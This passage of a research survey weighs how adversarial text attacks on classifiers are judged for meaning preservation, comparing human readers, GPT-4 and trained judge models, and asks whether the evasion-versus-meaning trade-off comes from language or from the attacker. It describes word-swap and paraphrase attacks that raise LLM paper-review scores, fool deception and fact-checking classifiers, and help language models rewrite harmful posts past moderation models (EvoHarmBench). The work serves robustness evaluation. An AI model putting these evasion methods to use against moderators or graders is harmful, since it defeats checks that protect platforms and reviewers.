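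The share of altered texts that readers "suspected" depends on the cutoff on this scale. It is 27% if only ratings of 4 and 5 count, and 71% if every rating above 1 counts. Tonni and colleagues point out that the looser cutoff comes closer to the 60.3% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. However, it also raises the share of originals suspected, from 17% to 61%. The difference between altered and original texts is ten percentage points at either cutoff, compared with 39 in the earlier study.

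Part of that gap may come from the earlier questionnaire, which asked participants to judge a review's sentiment, grammar and clarity before saying whether a computer had altered it. This probably made them read more closely. The two studies also rank attacks differently. BAE's text was the most suspicious of the four attacks in the newer study but less suspicious than TextFooler's in the older one, and Tonni and colleagues don't know why.

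Instructions had a smaller effect. In another survey, Tonni and colleagues told the workers, correctly, that most of the texts were computer-altered. The average suspicion rating rose to 2.42 for originals and 2.64 for altered text, so the workers became more suspicious of both but no better at telling them apart. Suspicion was almost unrelated to similarity scores (the strongest correlation was −0.14, with BLEURT), so a high similarity score is weak evidence that a text looks natural.

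Readers may miss an edit more easily in a long document. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this using research papers and 31 master's and PhD students who knew the field. The students first compared a clean paper with an attacked one and tried to identify the attacked one. They then read one attacked paper, knowing which attack had produced it, and tried to find the altered paragraph.

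| Attack | Couldn't tell which paper | Correct about the paper | Correct about the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 55% | 62% | 96% |
| PuncAttack (stray punctuation) | 41% | 88% | 69% |
| TextFooler | 45% | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 72% | 50% | 8% |
| StyleAdv (biblical style) | 24% | 73% | 21% |

The two columns often add up to more than 100%, so the percentages for choosing the paper must leave out the students who couldn't tell. If each student judged one pair per attack, the 50% for BERT-ATTACK comes from only about nine answers. The results for paragraphs are clearer. Students who knew what to look for nearly always found misspellings but rarely found word substitutions.

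Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT-ATTACK preserves meaning. But in the example they print, the attack changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". The edited sentence makes a different claim about the method, yet it reads well, and someone without the original has no reason to suspect it. Readers' failure to notice an edit shows only that it looks natural. To judge whether the meaning survived, they need the original or knowledge of the facts.

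### Agreement and cost

Even on simple questions, readers often disagree about attacked text. Three workers rated each of 315 film reviews for Tonni and colleagues, and all three gave the same rating to only 43. AdvGLUE's workers had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.26 on the sentiment of attacked film reviews. After the filtering, agreement rose to 0.52, partly because the four-vote rule had removed the texts they disagreed about. Adding readers averages out careless mistakes, but it can't settle the meaning of a sentence that an attack has made ambiguous.

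Paying people to check an attack's final output costs little. Tonni and colleagues paid $0.13 per sentence, assuming each would take a minute, so five readings of 100 rewrites would cost $65 before fees. Harder tasks take longer. In a study of counterfactual text described below, participants needed an average of 45 minutes for 15 texts, or about three minutes each.

During its search, TextFooler queried BERT about 166 times per short film review, so having one person read every candidate for 1,000 reviews would cost more than $21,000.

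### Language models as judges

In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with human judges on the output of five attacks. The table shows each attack's reported success rate and its success rate after people or GPT-4 had removed the rewrites that changed the meaning.

| Attack | Reported | After human check | After GPT-4 check | USE similarity |
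|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% | 86.1 |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% | 86.3 |
| Faster genetic attack | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% | 85.8 |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 86.5 |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 86.9 |

By this test, GPT-4 is a much better judge of meaning than an embedding. Its figure was within seven points of the human figure for every attack, and it ranked the same attacks best and worst as people did. USE embeddings gave all five attacks nearly the same similarity and scored BAE highest, though people rejected its rewrites most often.

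Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller judge, AVLLM, from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 score about 13,700 rewrites from 1 to 5 and explain each score, and used most of these examples as training data. AVLLM gave the same score as people 86% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4, and both were within one point of the human score 99% of the time.

A model trained to imitate GPT-4 agrees with people better than GPT-4 does, which is odd. The agreement figures are also raw percentages, not corrected for chance. If most rewrites deserve a score of 1 or 2, even a careless judge will often match the human scores. Agreement within one point is too loose a standard, because a single point can decide whether a rewrite counts as successful. For example, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on short film reviews was 50.3% when rewrites needed an AVLLM score of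 at least 2, and 16.0% when they needed at least 3.

AVLLM is small enough to run during a search. Across four attacks on short film reviews, requiring an AVLLM score of at least 3 cut the average success rate from 86.2% to 52.3%, but raised the average share of reviews with a successful rewrite that GPT-4 accepted from 25.6% to 37.8%. The average time per successful rewrite rose from about 3 seconds to 34. The improvement is less certain because GPT-4 also supplied AVLLM's training scores. If GPT-4 tends to miss some kind of damage, AVLLM has probably learned to miss it too, and the final check by GPT-4 won't reveal it. Zhou and colleagues present as an improvement one rewrite that changed "it really wasn't worth seeing" to "it almost wasn't needed seeing".

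Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o for a simpler task in their evaluation of LBA. It labelled each rewrite, and they counted how often its label matched the original. For two kinds of film review and five attacks, the match rate was within about four points of the average for their ten human volunteers. The comparison is rough because the rewrites GPT-4o read came from searches with smaller query budgets than those the volunteers read. GPT-4o also classed only 28–38% of the short rewrites as fully understandable, depending on the attack, which means that many rewrites kept the label but were hard to follow.

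Some researchers combine the judge model with a mechanical check, such as the limit on edit distance in *perturber*. This limit can stop a large rewrite that the judge has wrongly accepted, but a small one can still pass because it stays within the limit.

### Choosing a judge for counterfactual text

The judge of a label-changing counterfactual has to confirm that the true label changed. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested which models do this best. Five language models wrote counterfactuals by two methods for news stories, film reviews and sentence pairs. Various judge models labelled the results, and 90 people labelled a sample of 45 from each combination.

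The researchers grouped the judges by their relation to the model that wrote the text. A judge could be the same model, another model from the same family, a version distilled from a stronger model, or an unrelated model with or without extra training on the dataset. For each group, they divided the number of times it came closest to the readers' label flip rate by the number of times it was furthest away. Unrelated models without extra training had the highest ratio, 2.17. Of the three groups whose ratios the paper gives, unrelated models with extra training had the lowest, 0.54.

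High accuracy on ordinary text therefore did not guarantee good judgement. A BERT model trained on the news data scored 95 out of 100 on ordinary stories, and the general-purpose model Phi-4 scored 80. But on one set of news counterfactuals, BERT's flip rate was 45 points below the readers', while Phi-4's was only 19 below. The ratio is a crude measure because it gives a narrow win the same weight as a wide one. On that set, four of the seven judges were within two points of each other, and with only 45 texts, the readers' rate of 80% has a standard error of about six points.

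Even the best judge differed from the readers by 22.78 points on average, and the direction depended on the task. The judges mostly found fewer flips than readers did in news stories and more in film reviews. For sentence pairs, readers found that every counterfactual from every generator had changed the label, while the judges' rates were between 14 and 62 points lower. (The paper describes the signs in its table the other way round, but a judge can't have a flip rate above 100%.)

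A perfect score for all the sentence pairs is hard to believe, and the readers may be partly at fault. One news counterfactual inserts "stock market" and "National Exchange" into a report about the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson. The paper suggests that readers who don't know Johnson may rely on such keywords and label the story business news. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the texts as "explanations" and the study as being about how people simulate a model's behaviour, which is a different task from judging what a text is about. The 22.78 points therefore measure disagreement between judges and readers, some of which is probably due to reader error.

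### When the judge shares the classifier's errors

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the target classifier. In the extreme case, the two are the same model answering the same question. Every adversarial text that fools the classifier then also fools the judge, which reports that the true label has changed, so joint success is always zero. For counterfactuals meant to change the true label, the judge counts every changed prediction as a changed label, so the generator gets a perfect score for its flips.

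Partial overlap shifts the results in the same directions, but by less. This matters in practice because models used as judges can also be targets. Guo and colleagues fooled a small GPT-4o model on 71.7% of short film reviews. They used GPT-4o to check rewrites aimed at BERT, which wasn't circular, but the same check would be a poor way to evaluate the attack on GPT-4o.

Lin and colleagues show that standard attacks can also raise the scores that language models give to text. They used TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and three other attacks against four language models that graded research papers. They counted an attack as successful if the total score over all aspects of the review rose by at least one point, which happened for 71% to 92% of the papers. TextFooler raised GPT-4o's total by an average of 4.7 points.

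Some of that rise could be luck, since each search tried about 25 to 70 versions and kept the highest-scoring one. The models were grading papers, not comparing two texts for meaning, so this is indirect evidence about judges of meaning. It does show that edits designed for small classifiers can affect much larger models, and that a larger judge doesn't guarantee independent errors.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

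If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. Let *r* again be the share of evading rewrites that kept their meaning. The judge's *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of those good rewrites that it accepts. Its *specificity*, *c*, is the share of the bad ones that it rejects. The share of all evading rewrites that the judge accepts is then

*o* = *s* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*)

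The first part counts good rewrites and the second counts bad ones that slipped through. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*o* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the evading rewrites, and human review of a sample shows that it has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The true share of rewrites that preserve meaning is then (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65 = 0.77. Out of 1,000 rewrites, the judge accepted about 731 of the 769 that preserve meaning and 69 of the 231 that don't. The correction is small because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. If sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 1, the judge is hardly better than guessing, and the formula magnifies any error in the sample.

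The sample used to measure the judge's sensitivity has to come from rewrites that evaded the classifier. If the judge and the classifier share errors, the judge will recognise a smaller proportion of meaning-preserving rewrites in that group than among rewrites in general, so a sensitivity measured on ordinary paraphrases would be too high.

A small sample also limits precision. Suppose the judge reads 1,000 evading rewrites and people read a random 100 of them. Only about 23 of the 100 will be bad, so the estimate of specificity is rough, and the corrected share has a standard error of about five points. An estimate from the 100 human readings alone would have a standard error of about four points.

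Researchers can make better use of the same readings by measuring the share of accepted rewrites that kept their meaning and the share of rejected rewrites that did, then weighting these shares by how often the judge accepts and rejects. In the example, this gives 0.80 × 0.91 + 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.77, with a standard error of about three percentage points. The formula with sensitivity and specificity is useful mainly for applying the judge's known error rates to texts that nobody has read.

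The same formula also applies to human readers. Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave the original label to 71.9% of the rewrites and the correct label to 88.8% of the unaltered reviews. If they were equally accurate on rewrites with a clear new label, then (0.719 + 0.888 − 1) / (0.888 + 0.888 − 1) = 0.78, so the attacks changed the true label of about 22% of the reviews. But a damaged review may have no clear label, and readers would then pick the original one half the time. With *c* at 0.5, the formula gives 0.56, so about 44% of the reviews lost their clear label. We can't tell from the study which assumption is closer to the truth.

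### When the error rates differ between attacks

Reusing a judge's error rates is safe only if they are the same for every attack. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the rewrites from each of two attacks, and for both it accepts 95% of the rewrites that preserve meaning (its sensitivity). One attack makes spelling changes, and the judge rejects 95% of the rewrites that fail to preserve meaning (its specificity). The other substitutes plausible words, and the judge rejects only half of the rewrites that fail. The share of rewrites that actually preserve meaning is then 83% for the first attack and 67% for the second. A researcher who used the average specificity for both would wrongly conclude that the two attacks preserve meaning equally well.

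In a real case from Zhou and colleagues, PWWS and the faster genetic attack had almost the same success rate after the human check, 29.0% and 28.8%, but the genetic attack led by 35.3% to 29.1% after GPT-4's check. Using the same pair of error rates for both attacks can't correct this, because the formula always gives a higher *r* to the attack whose rewrites the judge accepts more often. That is the genetic attack, although people accepted a smaller share of its rewrites than of PWWS's. A2T's lead over the genetic attack also shrank, from 16 points after the human check to 4 after GPT-4's.

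The remedy is to have people read a separate sample from each attack and each task, since the judges of counterfactual text erred in different directions on news and film reviews. At the prices above, 100 rewrites with five readers each would cost $65 per attack, a small expense for reducing the risk of ranking the attacks wrongly.

People need to read a separate sample of the final output when an attack has used the judge as a filter, as AVLLM does. Every rewrite in that output has passed the judge, so *o* is 1. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the formula gives 0.70 / 0.65, or 108%, which is impossible. The earlier error rates no longer apply because the only bad rewrites left are ones the judge failed to recognise.

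## Whether the trade-off lies in language or in the attacker

Even with perfect human judgements, a joint success rate describes one attacker on one set of texts. If an attacker fools the classifier mostly by damaging the meaning, it may be because almost every rewrite that fools this classifier damages the meaning, or because the attacker missed rewrites that fool it and preserve the meaning. The second case should worry the classifier's owner much more, since a better attacker could find those rewrites.

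### Two sets of rewrites

For a text *x*, let *K*(*x*) be the set of all rewrites that keep its meaning, in whichever sense the study requires, and let *W*(*x*) be the set of all rewrites that the classifier gets wrong. Joint success on *x* is possible exactly when the two sets overlap:

*K*(*x*) ∩ *W*(*x*) ≠ ∅

Let *v* be the share of texts for which they do. An attack can succeed only on those texts, so its joint success rate *J* can't be higher than *v*:

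*J* ≤ *v*

A measured rate is therefore only a lower bound on the classifier's weakness. A high *J* shows that the sets often overlap, but a low *J* may only mean that the attacker searched badly or ran out of queries. If several attackers work on the same texts, the share of texts on which at least one succeeds is a better lower bound than any single attacker's rate. These bounds assume that the judges accept only rewrites that preserve the meaning. Otherwise, the measured rate can be higher than *v*.

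An upper bound is much harder to get, because someone would have to check every rewrite. Ten words with five possible substitutes each give 6<sup>10</sup> versions, about 60 million. Mayne and colleagues could check every rewrite only for very simple inputs, and in those cases the trade-off came from the models.

The size of the overlap also matters. Suppose 2% of a text's faithful paraphrases fool the classifier. An attacker who tries paraphrases at random has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>) of finding at least one that works in ten tries, and an 87% chance in a hundred. The same classifier would therefore look fairly safe in a study that allows ten tries and very weak in one that allows a hundred.

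The rules of the attack also limit which part of the overlap an attacker can reach. An attacker that may only swap single words can't use a faithful rewrite that reorders the sentence. The trade-off could therefore be unavoidable for word swaps but avoidable for paraphrases.

### People swapping single words

People know what words mean, so they should be good at finding faithful rewrites if any exist. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowd workers to attack a RoBERTa sentiment classifier by replacing words in film reviews, without adding or deleting any. The workers saw the classifier's response after each change, and the interface highlighted the words that affected it most.

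The workers changed the prediction for 86% of reviews when they could use any words they liked, but for only 49% when they had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural. The two tasks used different reviews and always came in the same order, so the constraints may not explain the whole drop. But researchers with experience in language processing did even worse under the constraints than the crowd workers.

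Mozes and colleagues then ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews and had other people rate the sentiment of the rewritten reviews. In the table, the column for both goals is the evasion rate multiplied by the share of evading rewrites that kept the original sentiment. This figure is approximate because the researchers left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating. The query counts are averages for rewrites that met both goals.

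| Attacker | Evasion rate | Sentiment kept | Both | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |

TextFooler found sentiment-preserving rewrites for about nine in ten of these reviews, while the workers found them for about a quarter. The workers' low rate came from how they searched rather than from a lack of such rewrites, at least when the only requirement is to keep the sentiment. A researcher with only the human results might therefore underestimate how many of the reviews can be rewritten this way.

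That is a weak requirement for a long review. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses the phrase's meaning, but readers still rated the review as very negative because the rest of it was. TextFooler's 92% doesn't contradict the success rate of about 14% that Morris and colleagues found on similar reviews after tightening its filters, because the two figures use different definitions of *K*(*x*).

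Surprisingly, people kept the sentiment less often than the programs did, perhaps because the highlighting drew them to the words that carry it. In a follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) found that which words people replaced depended on how common a word was, how much it affected the classifier and what sentiment it expressed. The workers' unsuccessful rewrites kept the sentiment 90% of the time, compared with 58% for the successful ones, so for them there was indeed a trade-off between evading the classifier and preserving meaning.

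The workers' main advantage was that they needed only 11 queries per success, though that count excludes the queries used for highlighting, about one per word. Among the successful rewrites that kept the sentiment, readers found the human ones about as natural as the automatic ones. Mozes and colleagues conclude that the limits of word-level attacks may be unrealistic even for people, and suggest studying attacks that rephrase whole passages.

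### People and a language model paraphrasing statements

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, gave their attackers that freedom. People and a language model paraphrased short autobiographical statements to fool a deception classifier. The statements came from Hippocorpus, a collection of true and fabricated stories. The correct label depends on whether the event happened to the writer, so a rewritten lie that tells the same story is still a lie.

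The classifier, a version of ModernBERT, classified 78% of test statements correctly. The researchers attacked only statements that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. They recruited 330 people to rewrite one statement each, and had Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, make another 330 attacks. Both the people and the model had to change the classifier's answer while keeping the statement's meaning, writing naturally and staying within 20 words of the original length. After each try, they received the classifier's new answer and confidence. They had up to ten tries and stopped as soon as the answer changed.

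| | Lies made to pass as true | True statements made to pass as lies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 117 of 223 (52%) |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% | 150 of 278 (54%) |

People and Llama had nearly equal overall success rates, but they succeeded on different statements. People overturned about half of the classifier's judgements of true statements, while Llama overturned almost none. Llama was much better at overturning judgements of lies. Testing with Llama alone would therefore have made the classifier look much more robust on true statements than it was, and testing with people alone would have done the same for lies.

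The language of the rewrites helps explain Llama's failure. People used more words about thinking, which theories of deception associate with lying, when they made true statements look like lies, and fewer when they disguised lies. Llama used fewer in both cases, making much the same changes whichever answer it was aiming for. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and honest may have left them with a poor grasp of how lies sound. This is speculative, and they tested only simple prompts. Qwen 3, another model they considered, lowered the classifier's confidence in true statements by an average of 17 points, compared with about 10 for Llama.

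Much of the success with lies required no search. When Llama paraphrased each lie once, with no mention of deception, the classifier labeled 35.4% of the results true. With the adversarial instructions, Llama's first try succeeded 53.8% of the time. Plain paraphrasing changed the classifier's answer for only 0.8% of true statements. If these paraphrases were faithful, the overlap between the two sets is large for lies and small for true statements, though the human results suggest that it is far from empty.

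### What happened to the rewrites that lost the meaning

The human figures leave out many attempts. Pfründer and colleagues first removed 37 people who failed attention checks, which left 293. They then had 349 other people rate the rewrites for meaning, and removed 70 human rewrites but none of Llama's based on those ratings.

Removing a rewrite because it lost the meaning takes it out of both the successes and the attempts. A measure of joint success should instead count it as a failed attempt, whether or not it fooled the classifier. The human rate then falls from 52% to 40% (117 of 293).

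Llama's results have a similar gap because the researchers removed 52 of its attacks in which at least one try was too short, a mistake the web interface prevented people from making. If those attacks also count as failures, Llama's success rate falls from 54% to 45%.

People still outperform Llama on true statements after these corrections. The published results imply that people succeeded on 48 of the 92 true statements in the final sample. Even if all 70 excluded rewrites had started from true statements and were counted as failures, people's success rate would be 48 out of 162, or 30%, still far above Llama's 4.2%.

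The method of choosing the 70 is also open to question. The researchers removed the lowest-rated human rewrites one by one until there was no longer strong statistical evidence that the human rewrites as a group scored worse than the originals. They set no minimum rating for individual rewrites. The cut-off therefore depends on the size of the study. With more rewrites of the same quality, the evidence would have been stronger, and they would probably have had to remove a larger share. The procedure also doesn't show that each of the remaining 223 kept the original's meaning.

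### Whether a summary can test meaning

The raters saw a summary of about three sentences and rated from 1 to 5 whether the text "follows realistically from the summary". They never compared a rewrite with its original. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* had used the same question. Its ratings can't show whether a rewrite changed details that the summary leaves out.

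Hippocorpus also makes meaning preservation hard to check. One group of people wrote true stories with summaries, and a second group invented stories from those summaries, so a true story and an invented one can fit the same summary equally well. Someone could replace an invented story with the true story behind it, and the result would probably pass a meaning-preservation check even though the correct label had changed.

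The averages are another reason for doubt. The originals scored 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and the human rewrites 3.15. An original keeps its own meaning perfectly, so no rewrite could score higher on a pure test of meaning. Llama's small lead wasn't statistically significant, but the originals' modest score shows that the question also measures something else, probably how well the text reads. One printed human rewrite has a lower-case "i" and stray capitals, while Llama's version of the same statement is polished. The researchers had also cut the originals to about 500 characters, so a summary may describe events missing from the shortened text.

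The test may therefore have underrated clumsy but faithful human rewrites and overrated fluent ones from Llama. If so, the corrected 40% for people could be too low, and Llama's 90.6% on lies could be too high. Checking this would require comparing the rewrites with the originals detail by detail.

### Rewriting with few queries

An attacker on a real platform can't test thousands of versions of a post. Przybyła and colleagues therefore allowed only 50 queries per text when they evaluated TREPAT, their attack on misinformation classifiers. They tested one form of TREPAT that submits a language model's paraphrases directly and another that breaks the paraphrases into small changes and searches for a combination that works. The table compares both forms with BERT-ATTACK, the strongest attack in the original BODEGA tests, when the target is a BERT classifier. The similarity scores are average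 BLEURT scores for successful rewrites.

| Task (average length) | BERT-ATTACK: evasion | Similarity | Whole paraphrases: evasion | Similarity | Small changes: evasion | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (24 words) | 35% | 0.72 | 56% | 0.54 | 39% | 0.71 |
| Fact-checking (41 words) | 31% | 0.76 | 64% | 0.73 | 44% | 0.82 |
| Rumours (320 words) | 5% | 0.53 | 17% | 0.69 | 14% | 0.87 |
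| Hyperpartisan news (709 words) | 0% | – | 30% | 0.90 | 19% | 0.94 |

With a limit of 50 queries, BERT-ATTACK never succeeded on the news articles, although it had done best there without a limit. It begins by testing how much each word matters, so on a 709-word article it uses all 50 queries before replacing anything. When the researchers skipped that step and picked words at random, it succeeded on 11% of the articles. The classifier was just as weak as before, and the original attack failed because it ran out of queries.

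The two versions of TREPAT show a trade-off in every task. The version that uses whole paraphrases fools the classifier more often than the version that makes small changes, but it scores lower on similarity. The small-change version still beats BERT-ATTACK on both measures for fact-checking and rumours. If the similarity scores are roughly right, the language allowed better results on those two tasks than BERT-ATTACK achieved.

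Allowing more queries can also change which attack looks best. TREPAT led when the limit was between 10 and 100 queries, but at 250 the attacks designed for unlimited queries began to catch up and gain an advantage.

The human check can't be used to calculate joint success rates from these results. The two linguists compared 350 pairs of rewrites, but the better rewrite in a pair may still not be good enough. Each pair also came from a text on which both attacks had succeeded, so the check excludes texts on which only one did. When both linguists read the same pair and made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time.

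*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter limit of ten queries, and the attacker saw only whether the system labelled a claim true or false. A language model rewrote political claims to fool four systems that look up evidence. A rewrite counted as a success only if it fooled the system and also passed two similarity thresholds and two checks by a judge model. The success rates against the four systems were 20%, 30%, 40% and 97%.

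The 97% is for ClaimBuster, an older system that often answered that it had too little information. The researchers counted that answer as an error, but it doesn't mean the system accepted a false claim.

The researchers set the thresholds so that no bad rewrite would pass all the checks in a sample of 200 claim pairs read by three annotators. That sample came from all stages of the search, whereas the final successes were only the rewrites that also fooled the system. These successes often contained hedges such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". A hedged claim is weaker than the original, and a false statement can become true if it says only what people have reported. So some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers to a changed claim.

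In tests of the proposed defence, another model simplified each rewrite before the check, and attack success rates fell by between 40% and 65%. This doesn't establish whether the trade-off lies in language or in the attacker, because the model's instructions included removing ambiguous qualifiers. The defence could work because simpler wording is easier for the system to process, or because the simplified text restates the original claim.

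### Changing only the attacker

The most direct test is to keep the target and the texts fixed and change the attacker. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) did this with 5,002 harmful posts from Chinese platforms. A language model rewrote the posts over 12 rounds, using feedback from the target moderation model. A rewrite counted as a success if it got past the moderation model and a judge model gave it at least half the maximum score for still conveying the harmful intent.

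With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ran it, 39.9% when Qwen3-32B ran it and 12.3% when GPT-5.5 ran it. GPT-5.5's low rate is a poor measure of its ability, because in 79% of cases it refused, wrote something harmless or gave a warning.

Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts before anyone rewrote them, partly because the researchers had collected posts that had already escaped a platform's moderation. An attacker that left the posts unchanged would therefore have succeeded three times as often as GPT-5.5 and almost as often as Qwen. Anyone who tested Gemini only with GPT-5.5 would have badly underestimated its weakness.

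The model that ran the attack also judged whether the intent had survived, so changing the attacker also changed the judge. Some of the gap between DeepSeek and Qwen could come from one model judging more strictly than the other.

Two annotators and a supervisor read 438 rewrites that had got past various moderators. They found the harmful intent in 84% of those the judge model had accepted and 77% of those it had rejected, so the judge could barely tell which rewrites kept the intent. Jian and colleagues treat their success rates as conservative lower bounds because the judge rejected so many rewrites that kept the intent, but it also accepted some that had lost it. If the 84% applies to the attack on Gemini, the accepted rewrites support a success rate of only about 61%. Including rejected rewrites that people would have accepted could raise the true rate above 73%, depending on how many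 of them got past Gemini.

The trade-off can depend on an attacker's instructions as well as on which attacker is used. In *Effective faking*, GPT-4o rewrote the same lies once to convince people and once to fool a simple classifier based on short word sequences. The classifier detected 80% of the original lies, 77% of the rewrites aimed at people and 55% of those aimed at the classifier. The rewrites aimed at the classifier also stayed closer to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 compared with 0.91. Better evasion didn't require larger changes here, at least as measured by embedding similarity.

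### Weighing the two readings

The evidence that the attacker causes the trade-off is strong when the rewrite only has to keep a broad property, such as a review's sentiment or a post's harmful intent. Different attackers had very different success rates on the same texts, so the lowest rates in these comparisons can't be limits set by language.

The evidence that the trade-off lies in language is strongest for single-word swaps that must preserve the full meaning. Chiang and Lee found that very few of the candidates that attacks consider are synonyms in the right sense, and success rates fell sharply when Morris and colleagues required replacements to match the original closely. These results don't prove that no text can both evade the model and preserve the meaning, but several search methods and human attackers have all had difficulty finding such text.

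Paraphrasing avoids the shortage of synonyms, so it should make it easier to combine evasion with preserved meaning. The high evasion rates fit that expectation, but the evidence that meaning is preserved is much weaker. The available checks rely on a short summary, a choice between two rewrites, or a judge model that people often disagree with. If many paraphrases changed the text's claims undetected, paraphrasing's advantage would be smaller than it appears.

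A study could help settle the question by running several attackers, including people, on the same texts and having readers compare each evading rewrite with its original. If the readers were careful, the share of texts with at least one faithful evading rewrite would be a sound lower bound on *v* for full content. If that share stayed low as stronger attackers were added and the query limit rose, the case that the trade-off lies in language would be much more convincing.
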